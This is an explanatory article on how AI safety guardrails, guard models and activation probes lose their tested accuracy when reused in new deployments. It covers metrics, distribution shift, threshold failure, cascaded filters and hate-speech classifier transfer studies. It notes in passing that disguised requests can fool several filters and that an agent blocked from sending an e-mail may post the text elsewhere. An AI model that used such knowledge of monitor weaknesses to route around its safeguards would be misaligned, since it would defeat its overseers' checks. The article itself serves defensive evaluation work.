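# Do AI safety classifiers and guardrails keep their tested performance in new deployments?

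## What guardrails are, how they are tested, and what changes when they are reused

A guardrail is a component that checks a language model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions an AI agent is about to take, and can block or flag them. It is separate from the training that teaches the main model to decline harmful requests. Developers add guardrails because that training sometimes fails, and because they can replace a guardrail without changing the model. Guardrails typically target instructions for making weapons, encouragement of self-harm, hate speech and leaks of personal data. "Safety classifier", "output filter" and "moderation model" are names for particular kinds of guardrail.

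Developers usually test a guardrail in one setting and then use it in many others. The validation setting is the data, users, written rules and surrounding system with which the guardrail was tested. The new setting is the deployment where it is reused. For example, a company might test a filter on messages to a general-purpose chatbot and get good results. It might then use the same filter in an assistant for hospital pharmacists, who routinely ask about opioids, poisons and fatal doses, without testing it on their questions.

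### Where a guardrail sits

An input guardrail labels the user's message as safe or unsafe before the main model answers, and an output guardrail labels the answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines the output guardrail as a function of both the question and the response. The question matters because "yes, that amount is enough" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked. Some output filters nevertheless receive only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate input and output checks at Anthropic with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated.

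Agents need checks in more places. In an agent, a language model acts through tools, such as by searching a database, running code or sending an e-mail. Microsoft's cloud service can apply guardrails at four points: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

A product's guardrail often has several parts. *NeMo Guardrails*, one of the toolkits that *guardscope* (2026) describes, lets developers program a sequence of checks around each call to the model. *LlamaFirewall* combines a detector of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), a check of an agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scan of the code the agent writes. When a guardrail flags a message, the application may refuse it, send it to a human reviewer or only log it. OpenAI advises users of its moderation service to treat the scores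 as signals for their own rules rather than as an automatic decision to block.

### The main kinds

Small text classifiers are the cheapest text guardrails. They take in a passage and return a score, often one for each category of harm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested three with 110 to 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and eleven larger models with between half a billion and 20 billion. Developers train a small classifier on examples that people have labelled under a policy, which is a written rule for which content or actions to block. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so the training process has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

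A guard model is a language model used as a guardrail, trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built an early one at Meta by further training Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama Guard's prompt has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with guidelines for each, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the format of the verdict. The model's first output word is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", the model also lists the numbers of the violated categories. Because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score.

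Later guard models vary the scheme. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or that reasonable policies might classify differently. An application can run the model in a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. One variant also scores a reply word by word as the main model produces it, so the application can stop the reply midway.

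An activation probe works on different material altogether. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These lists are the model's internal states, or activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them instead of the text, and the language model that produces them is the probe's backbone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version, which multiplies each token's activation vector *x*ⱼ by a learned weight vector *w* and averages over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

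score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Probes are appealing because they add little computation. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so this arithmetic is the only extra work. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need to do the same job.

Some guard models take the whole policy as part of their prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the developer's policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A games forum can paste in a rule about cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model. The distinction from ordinary guard models is not sharp, since Llama Guard's prompt also contains its list of categories. During training, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from that list. When they removed a category that an example violated, they changed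 the example's label to "safe", so that the verdict would depend on the categories listed in the prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that a reasoning model of this type is slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

To reduce costs, large developers chain these kinds of guardrails together. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, if the probe's score is very low or very high, the probe decides alone, and a language model decides the cases in between. Testing only the probe therefore doesn't measure how the full cascade will perform for users.

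### How a test produces a number

Validation begins with a test set, a collection of items labelled harmful or harmless and kept out of training. The labels come from different sources. At Meta, an in-house red team (staff whose job is to provoke failures) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Llama Guard. The Qwen Team had several of its own language models vote on each label and compared the votes with a small set labelled by people. For the largest dataset in their benchmark, Harsh and colleagues used toxicity scores from another classifier, Google's Perspective, and counted everything above 0.5 as harmful.

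Inan and colleagues split their data at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. This is standard practice, but the test items come from the same source as the training items, so the result measures performance on similar data. Some categories can also have very few test items. The whole Llama Guard dataset contains 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, so a random quarter holds about 22. Kramár and colleagues instead drew their test sets from different distributions than those they used to train the probes and tune the cut-off.

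The cut-off is the threshold, the score at or above which the guardrail blocks or flags. Once a developer has fixed it, every test item falls into one of four cells. Suppose that the company in the pharmacist case tested its chatbot filter on 2,000 messages, half of them harmful, and got these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

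The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 930 of 1,000, or 93%. Other names for it are true-positive rate and recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Together the two make up the filter's operating point. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 930 of 970, or about 96%. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate in a single number, their harmonic mean:

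F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

For the table, this gives 0.94. The counts are invented but plausible. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a successor to Llama Guard, reports an F1 of 0.939 and a false-positive rate of 4.0% for English responses on Meta's own test set.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so a developer has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with most weight on false alarms. Such decisions can change the error rates a lot. Using the same Qwen3Guard model, Harsh and colleagues found a detection rate of 84% when they counted its "controversial" label as unsafe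 and 47% when they counted it as safe. Their precision figures imply false-positive rates of roughly 46% and 7%, respectively. All the harmless items in that benchmark came from one dataset of web text, so the false-positive rates may not hold for other data.

Some measures do not depend on a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it would not change if every score fell by 0.2, even though a filter with a fixed threshold would flag fewer messages. Inan and colleagues report a related measure, the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate. On their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. A hospital could not work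 out from either figure how many of its pharmacists' questions the filter would block.

Probability calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a guardrail's confidence scores match how often it is right. Of the messages that a well-calibrated filter scores at 0.8, about 80% are harmful. Engineers also use "calibrating" a threshold to mean choosing one, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

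### Why the same guardrail turns up in so many places

Building a guardrail from scratch takes a lot of data. The Qwen Team's training set has more than 1.19 million samples, which few hospitals or software firms could assemble. The finished models, however, are free to download under a permissive licence, as are OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models. She et al. point out that a team can add a guardrail to an existing system without retraining that system. Reuse also predates guard models. Inan et al. call tools built to moderate online comments a reasonable starting point, but they list several shortcomings, including that these tools don't distinguish between what a user asks and what an assistant replies.

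Many companies use a hosted guardrail instead of downloading one. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is free, accepts text or images, and returns a yes-or-no flag with a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI controls the underlying model and plans to keep upgrading it, and it warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration over time. A product's guardrail can therefore change even when the product's own code does not.

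Large organisations want to use one filter for all their AI applications. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets a customer define one guardrail centrally and enforce it on every model call that any of the customer's accounts makes through Amazon's Bedrock service. The same guardrail can also check models that Amazon does not host, and AWS names OpenAI's and Google's as examples. AWS advertises a "consistent level of safety" across applications and models. The configuration is the same everywhere, but testing is needed to show whether the error rates are too.

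### What can differ in the new setting

Six things can change when a guardrail moves to a new setting: the inputs, the text or format around them, the users and their language, the policy, the model that the guardrail protects or reads, and the prevalence of harm. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the old and new settings in the inputs, in how common harm is, or in what counts as harm. Each of these three kinds of shift requires different mathematics. In the hospital example, all six things change at once, so if the filter performs badly, nobody can tell from that result alone which changes are responsible. Finding out beforehand requires revalidation, which means measuring the guardrail's performance again in the new setting before relying on it there.

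The most obvious change is in the inputs. The chatbot's users wanted recipes, homework help and travel plans, and a message about a lethal dose was rare and worrying. A pharmacist, however, might ask how much paracetamol is toxic for a 12-kilogram child because a child of that weight has just come into the emergency department.

Even when both groups type the same question, the filter may receive different text. On the chatbot, the filter received a line or two from the user. The pharmacists' assistant first looks up relevant documents and attaches them to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The filter may now receive the question along with several pages of a drug reference, including warnings about overdose and dependence.

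Pharmacists also write differently from the public. "Pt on MTX, ANC 0.4, hold?" is a normal way to ask on a ward whether to pause a patient's methotrexate because a white-cell count is low. Pharmacists at a hospital in Warsaw write in Polish. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on English data and give no guarantee for other languages. Polish is not among the eight languages Meta lists as supported for Llama Guard 3. The Qwen Team lists 119 languages and dialects, but thirteen of them account for more than 94% of the training data.

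A new deployment may need the opposite policy. Llama Guard 3 has a category called "Specialized Advice", which treats a response containing specialised medical advice as a violation. That rule is defensible for a public chatbot, but giving such advice is the entire purpose of the hospital's assistant, so a filter that enforced the rule perfectly would block the assistant's intended answers. The hospital will also have prohibitions that the chatbot company never considered, such as one against recommending a dose without naming the source.

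Suppose also that the chatbot ran on one language model and the hospital has licensed another. An output filter then has to classify replies that differ in length, layout and style of refusal. The change affects an activation probe more fundamentally, because its weight vector *w* has one entry for each dimension of the activations at one layer of one model. The same dimension may not represent the same thing in another model, or in a later version of the same model.

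Finally, prevalence is the share of harmful items in the traffic. It was one half in the company's test set, but it might be one message in a thousand among hospital staff who have logged in under their own names. If the filter kept its detection rate of 93% and its false-positive rate of 4%, then out of 100,000 messages it would correctly flag 93 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 3,996 of the others. Precision would fall from 96% in the test to a little over 2%, so almost all the pharmacists' questions that the filter stopped would be legitimate.

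## What theory says about moving a classifier

In the hospital calculation, the filter's precision fell sharply because harmful messages had become rarer, although both of its error rates stayed the same. Other changes alter the error rates, and a new policy can make a previously correct verdict wrong. Statistical theory distinguishes these cases, which helps to work out which test results still hold in a new deployment and which failures a deployer could detect without labelling new data.

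### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write *x* for the text a guardrail receives and *y* for its correct label, harmful or harmless, under the policy in force. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of text and label, and it factors in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

P(*x*) describes the traffic as a whole, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a given text is harmful. P(*y*) is the prevalence of harmful texts, and P(*x* | *y*) describes what harmful and harmless texts look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers used several names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts, and proposed definitions based on which factor changes.

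In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) doesn't. For example, pharmacists ask about doses far more often than the public does, but any particular question is as harmless from a pharmacist as from anyone else. This shift can still greatly increase the false-positive rate. Suppose the chatbot filter flags 40% of harmless questions about doses and 3.6% of other harmless messages. If dose questions make up 1% of the chatbot's harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 4%. If they make up 60% of the hospital's, it is about 25%, even though the filter treats every message as it did in the test.

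In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the share of items in each class, P(*y*), changes, but the distribution of items within each class, P(*x* | *y*), doesn't. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the idea with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. The detection rate is measured only on harmful items and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones, so under pure label shift both carry over exactly. Precision changes because it also depends on how common harmful items are. Label shift is a strong assumption here, because the hospital's few harmful messages would have to resemble the harmful half of the chatbot company's test set, and its harmless messages would have to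 resemble the harmless half.

In concept shift, the relation between text and label, P(*y* | *x*), changes. In the simplest case, P(*x*) stays the same. For example, a reply that violates the public chatbot's rule against medical advice is acceptable under the hospital's policy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three kinds. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of tissue-image classifiers, gives some idea of the difference. When only the hospital changed, AUROC in the new setting was between 0.85 and 0.996. When the definition of the label changed, it was near 0.5, the level of chance. The comparison rests on only four pairs of datasets with different definitions, against twenty pairs of hospitals, and the transfers may have differed in other ways too.

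Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, and label shift for problems in which the label determines the input. Guardrails fit neither definition neatly. A policy assigns labels to texts, as in the first, but a user's intention to cause harm produces the text, as in the second. Real moves to new deployments also combine several kinds of shift, as when the hospital changes both the traffic and the policy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combinations aside because they considered them rare and, at the time, impossible to solve.

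### A bound on the error in the new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee that covers all these shifts at once. Their example was a spam filter that moves from one group of e-mail users to a new user. Error here means the share of all items that a classifier labels wrongly. For every classifier *h* in a family of classifiers *H*,

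error in new setting(*h*) ≤ error in old setting(*h*) + ½ *d* + λ

The divergence *d* measures how much the two settings differ for classifiers in *H*. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of inputs in the old setting and some fraction in the new one. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½ *d*. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of old-setting and new-setting error that any single classifier in *H* can achieve.

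The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier with the lowest combined error across the two settings. In the new setting, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement can rise by at most ½ *d* between the old setting and the new one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors. The new error of *h* is therefore at most its old error, plus ½ *d*, plus λ, the sum of the errors of *h*\* in the two settings.

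The chatbot filter mislabelled 110 of 2,000 test messages, an error of 5.5%. Suppose that any two classifiers disagree at most 20 percentage points more often on the hospital's traffic than on the chatbot's, and that λ is 3%. The bound then limits the filter's error on the hospital's traffic to 5.5% + 20% + 3% = 28.5%. λ is large if the two policies contradict each other on common texts, because any classifier that labels those texts correctly in one setting mislabels them in the other.

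In practice, nobody can calculate these values. Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also calls λ non-estimable. The divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, which is intractable to compute even for linear ones. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a linear classifier to tell old texts from new ones, but this gives a lower limit on the divergence, and a valid guarantee needs an upper limit. When they tried this on Amazon reviews, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews, the new setting, was already well above ½, so the sum couldn't guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

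Later bounds mostly have the same problems. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviewed 25 of them. In 22, at least one term could not be estimated without labels from the new setting or an untestable assumption, and none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds for neural networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They built both tasks so that covariate shift held and the old setting covered every kind of image in the new one. All four bounds were still above 1, the highest possible error rate. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to tighten the bounds, but these results also assumed perfect knowledge of how much more or less common each image was in the new setting.

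Even a tight bound on overall error would be of limited use to the hospital. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing has an error rate of 0.1%, so a guarantee that the error is below 1% would not show that the filter catches any harmful messages.

The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong. In the Amazon experiment, reviews that the linear classifier could more easily tell apart from clothing reviews were also worse training data for classifying clothing reviews. A hospital could run the same test on chatbot messages and pharmacists' questions, and would probably find them very easy to separate because of the vocabulary. The theory would then offer no useful guarantee about the filter's performance, but the filter could still work well, since the error can be small even when its upper limit is large.

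### What unlabelled traffic cannot show

A new deployment produces plenty of text but very few labels. Unlabelled text can reveal a change in P(*x*) but not a change in what counts as harm, so the text alone isn't enough to judge the guardrail.

Suppose the hospital's assistant has produced 100,000 replies, and the filter has passed 20,000 that contain specific medical advice. Those are 20,000 mistakes under the public chatbot's policy, but none under the hospital's. The texts, the scores and the share of flagged replies are the same under either policy, so no statistic computed from them can show whether the filter made 20,000 mistakes or none. The hospital at least knows that its policy differs from the chatbot's. Two organisations that both prohibit "encouragement of self-harm" may not know that they instruct their labellers differently.

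Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If a deployer knows the old joint distribution and the new P(*x*) perfectly but makes no further assumptions about the classifier, they can determine its accuracy in the new setting only when their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(*y* | *x*). Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy without new labels works for every kind of shift.

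Garg and colleagues give an example of traffic that fits two explanations equally well. The numbers here are added to illustrate it. In the old setting, half the messages are harmful. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless messages and 2 for harmful ones. The filter flags every score of 2 or higher, so it catches 50% of harmful messages and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. In the new setting, the overall distribution of scores is a mixture of the same two curves, with 90% of the weight on the lower curve and 10% on the upper one, and the filter flags about 7% of messages.

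The logs fit label shift and covariate shift equally well. Under label shift, 10% of the messages are harmful and the filter still catches half of them, which gives an overall error of 7%. Under covariate shift, a message with a given score is just as likely to be harmful as before. About 28% of messages are then harmful, and the filter catches only about 24% of those, which gives an overall error of 22%.

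*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that unlabelled data may not be enough to adapt a classifier, even when the old and new texts are very similar and the same labelling rule applies to both. In its example, inputs are points on a line. The old setting contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new setting contains only even-numbered points. If the points lie close together, simple classifiers that cut the line at a single place can barely distinguish the two sets. No point occurs in both sets, so a single rule can fit all the old labels and still label the even points either all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's error rates under those two possibilities add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them. The paper also gives two tasks with identical unlabelled data where importance weighting (giving more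 weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic) corrects the classifier in one task and makes it fail in the other.

The construction is a worst case, and real text is rarely so perverse. Its practical lesson is that every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about the shift. Tasche (2023) makes the corresponding point about prevalence: estimating it from unlabelled data is an ill-posed problem until one restricts which shifts are possible. If the restriction is label shift, the method of Lipton and colleagues works, and for a filter with two verdicts it reduces to simple algebra:

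prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the chatbot filter kept its tested detection rate of 93% and false-positive rate of 4%, a hospital that saw it flag 4.09% of messages would correctly infer a prevalence of 0.1%. If the pharmacists' vocabulary raised the false-positive rate to 6%, the filter would flag about 6.1% of messages, and the same formula would give a prevalence of about 2.3%, more than twenty times too high. The hospital would mistake the filter's loss of accuracy for an increase in dangerous messages from its staff. Breitholtz and Johansson note that the covariate-shift assumption also cannot be verified statistically.

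### How ranking can survive while the operating point fails

Even when the policy stays the same and the guardrail still separates harmful items from harmless ones, its threshold can be in the wrong place. A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-positive rate at a threshold *t* is the part of that distribution at or above *t*:

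false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((*t* − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In validation, μ is 0 and σ is 1, and a threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the mean rises by 0.5 in the new setting, the argument of Φ falls to 1.826 and the false-positive rate becomes about 3.4%. A rise of 1.0 makes it about 9.2%. A wider spread does similar damage without any change in the mean: with a deviation of 1.3, the rate is about 3.7%.

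For AUROC, the harmful scores matter as well. Let them be normal with mean 3.608 and deviation 1, which gives a detection rate of 90% at the same threshold. For two normal distributions, AUROC depends only on the difference between the means and on the two deviations:

AUROC = Φ((μ harmful − μ harmless) / √(σ² harmful + σ² harmless))

If both means rise by the same amount, the difference stays the same and AUROC doesn't move.

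| Change in the new setting | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 90% | 0.995 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 96% | 0.995 |
| All scores rise by 1.0 | 9.2% | 99% | 0.995 |
| All scores fall by 1.0 | 0.04% | 61% | 0.995 |
| Only harmless scores rise by 1.0 | 9.2% | 90% | 0.967 |
| Deviation of harmless scores grows to 1.3 | 3.7% | 90% | 0.986 |

If all scores rise, a deployer who re-tested with only harmful prompts would see detection improve and might conclude that the filter had got better. If all scores fall by 1.0, users complain less, but the filter misses almost four in ten harmful items. AUROC is the same in both cases.

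An activation probe's scores can easily all rise by the same amount. If an update to the backbone adds the same vector *b* to every activation, the simple probe's score for every prompt changes by exactly *w* · *b*, where *w* is the probe's weight vector. This changes the share of prompts above the threshold but not their ranking. For a text classifier, attaching a retrieved page of overdose warnings to every question might have a roughly similar effect, though the rise might not be equal for harmful and harmless questions.

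A given shift raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is strict. A rise of 0.5 multiplies a rate of 50% by about 1.4, to 69%, but it multiplies a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by almost 5. Developers choose strict thresholds because false alarms are disruptive in ordinary traffic, so small shifts have the largest relative effect at the thresholds that matter most commercially.

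The normal model seems to describe at least one kind of guardrail fairly well, though real scores need not be normal. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while they replaced the backbone. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% with almost no change in AUROC. They then tried to account for the changes using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. The calculated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in about 90% of 63 preregistered cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had moved. The calculation used scores collected after the update, from the same prompts used to measure the rate, so it explains the changes but doesn't forecast them.

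A threshold can also fail while the classifier's ranking and probability calibration both hold. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from two other failures, in which harmful items no longer rank above harmless ones, or the ranking holds but the scores lose their numerical meaning. A threshold can fail this way under covariate shift. Suppose that 80% of messages scored at 0.8 are still harmful, but the new users send many more of these borderline messages. The harmless 20% then make up a larger share of all harmless traffic, so the false-positive rate rises even though every score means what it did before. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate from one harmless population to another "calibration transfer", although the term does not refer to the calibration of probabilities.

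### Why rare harm makes most flags wrong

The hospital's collapse in precision is an instance of Bayes' rule. Write π for the prevalence, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

A guardrail with *D* = 90% and *F* = 1% has a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages in every 10,000 and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 48% of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 0.01%, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages in every million, but also 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

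The relation is simpler in odds. Before a flag, the odds that a message is harmful are π to 1 − π. A flag multiplies those odds by *D*/*F*, which stays at 90 for this guardrail if only the prevalence changes. Odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9,999 become 90 to 9,999. For half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.01%, the guardrail would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its current rate.

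F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it also falls, from 0.94 on the balanced test set to 0.62 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.018 at 0.01%. An F1 score is therefore meaningful only together with the prevalence of its test set. By contrast, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that, for a calibrated classifier, AUROC equals accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences, and that it gives no information about precision.

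How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag triggers a check by a second model, 9,999 needless checks in a million messages may be acceptable. If it locks the user's account or sends the case to a nurse for review, the same guardrail could be unusable.

Prevalence also changes the best threshold, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues show for two normal distributions. With the scores from the table above, a threshold of about 1.8 minimises total errors when half the messages are harmful. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the threshold that minimises them is about 4.4, which makes the guardrail miss about 77% of harmful messages. Few deployers would accept that, which is a reason to set thresholds by how bad each kind of error is instead of by total errors.

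### What happens when guardrails are combined

If one guardrail is unreliable in the new setting, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, and that the system blocks a message if either one flags it. Harm gets through only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses | first misses)

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages when tested separately, the share that gets past both depends on how much their misses overlap. It is 1% (10% × 10%) if the misses are independent, 8% if the second filter misses 80% of what the first misses, and 10% if they miss exactly the same messages, in which case the second filter adds nothing. The separate test results are compatible with all three.

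It is risky to assume that two guardrails make errors independently. Developers may train them on overlapping public datasets, label those datasets under similar policies or start from the same base model, so a request disguised as a translation exercise may fool both. Distribution shift can also make their errors dependent even if they were independent in the original tests. For example, if neither guardrail was trained on Polish, both may miss the same Polish messages.

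Adding filters can also increase false alarms. Five filters that each flag 1% of harmless messages independently will together flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If they all flag the same harmless messages, the total stays at 1%. If the filters miss the same harmful messages but raise false alarms independently, the system flags almost five times as many harmless messages as a single filter and catches no more harmful ones. Requiring two filters to agree before blocking reduces false alarms but increases misses. For example, two filters with independent errors, 90% detection and 1% false positives would together flag only 0.01% of harmless messages but miss 19% of harmful ones.

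*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a classical limit to such designs. The information available about a proposed action determines the lowest possible false-positive rate at each miss rate, and no combination of filters that use only that information can do better. Real filters may be far from this limit, so combining two that read the same text can still help. A filter with access to new information, such as the user's permissions or the contents of an attached file, can lower the limit itself.

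When filters run in sequence, the second also receives a different mix of messages than it would alone, because the first has already caught some. Suppose that 1,000 harmful test messages consist of 900 plain ones and 100 disguised ones. Tested alone, the second filter catches 880 of the plain messages and 20 of the disguised ones, a detection rate of 90%. In the product, the first filter catches all the plain messages and none of the disguised ones, so the second receives only the 100 disguised messages. It catches 20 of them, a detection rate of 20%. Together, the two filters miss 80 of the 1,000 harmful messages, or 8%.

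Prevalence falls at the same time. If 1% of the original traffic is harmful and the first filter also flags 1% of harmless messages, only about 0.1% of what reaches the second filter is harmful. If the second filter's false-positive rate on this remainder is still 1%, about 2% of its flags are correct, compared with the 48% expected from its own test results at 1% prevalence. Similarly, the language model in a cascade receives only the cases that the probe could not classify confidently. Lenders have long had a version of this problem. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe how the data for training a new credit model lacks the applicants whom the old model rejected. Likewise, if a developer trains a second filter on logged traffic, the training data lacks whatever the first filter blocked.

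Blocking can also change what users and agents do next. A user whose question the guardrail refuses may rephrase it, and an agent that cannot send an e-mail may try to post the same text to a shared folder. Scores and records collected without the guardrail don't include these reactions. Ray shows that once blocking influences later requests and actions, such data may not be enough to determine how the combined system will perform.

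## Tests on datasets the guardrail has not seen

A stricter test than a random split is to run the guardrail on a dataset that it was not trained on and that other people collected, from other users or by another method. This imitates a move to a new setting without requiring new labels. Researchers tested hate-speech classifiers this way several years before the first guard models appeared, and most of the results were poor.

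### The hate-speech studies

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested published hate-speech classifiers on each other's datasets. None transferred well. One had a published F1 of 93% on Waseem and Hovy's collection of tweets, but scored 33% and 47% on two other collections with similar labels.

A year later, *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete) looked into the reasons. They repeated the tests of two classifiers with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%, and found that test data had leaked into training in both. One classifier had learned its word representations from all the tweets, including the test tweets. The developers of the other had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Without these mistakes, the scores fell to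 73% and 80%. (These scores are macro-averaged, meaning they are the mean of the F1 for each class.) On a different dataset, from the SemEval 2019 competition, both classifiers scored about 47% and caught about 13% of the hateful tweets.

Much of the remaining problem came from two accounts that had written 65% of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection. Arango and colleagues calculated that a classifier could score 87% just by recognising those two accounts. When they split the same dataset so that no account's tweets appeared in both the training set and the test set, the scores fell to 44% and 35%.

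They then tried to repair the training data by limiting each author to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another collection. On the SemEval tweets, F1 for the hateful class rose from 21% to 53% for one classifier and from 22% to 62% for the other. However, while the first classifier's detection rate rose from 12.5% to 64.4%, its false-positive rate rose from 4.1% to 57.6%. It flagged far more tweets of both classes and separated them no better than before. The second classifier improved somewhat, but it now flagged two thirds of the harmless tweets.

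Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used BERT, a small language model, and four collections of tweets. They trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all four. The macro-averaged F1 scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
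| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Some test sets are harder than others, which complicates the usual comparison along the rows of such a table, between each classifier's score on its own dataset and its scores on others. The OLID classifier, for example, scored 0.77 on OLID and 0.92 on Founta. Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem, because every classifier in it is tested on the same tweets. On Founta's tweets, the Davidson and OLID classifiers came within two points of the one trained on Founta. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, no classifier trained on another dataset came within 18 points of the one trained on Waseem and Hovy.

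The datasets also use different definitions of abuse. Twitter had removed so many tweets by then that Waseem and Hovy's collection contained 2,910 sexist tweets but only 17 racist ones, while OLID had very little sexist language. A classifier trained on OLID labeled 57% of the sexist tweets inoffensive. This result reflects both covariate shift and concept shift, and the score alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

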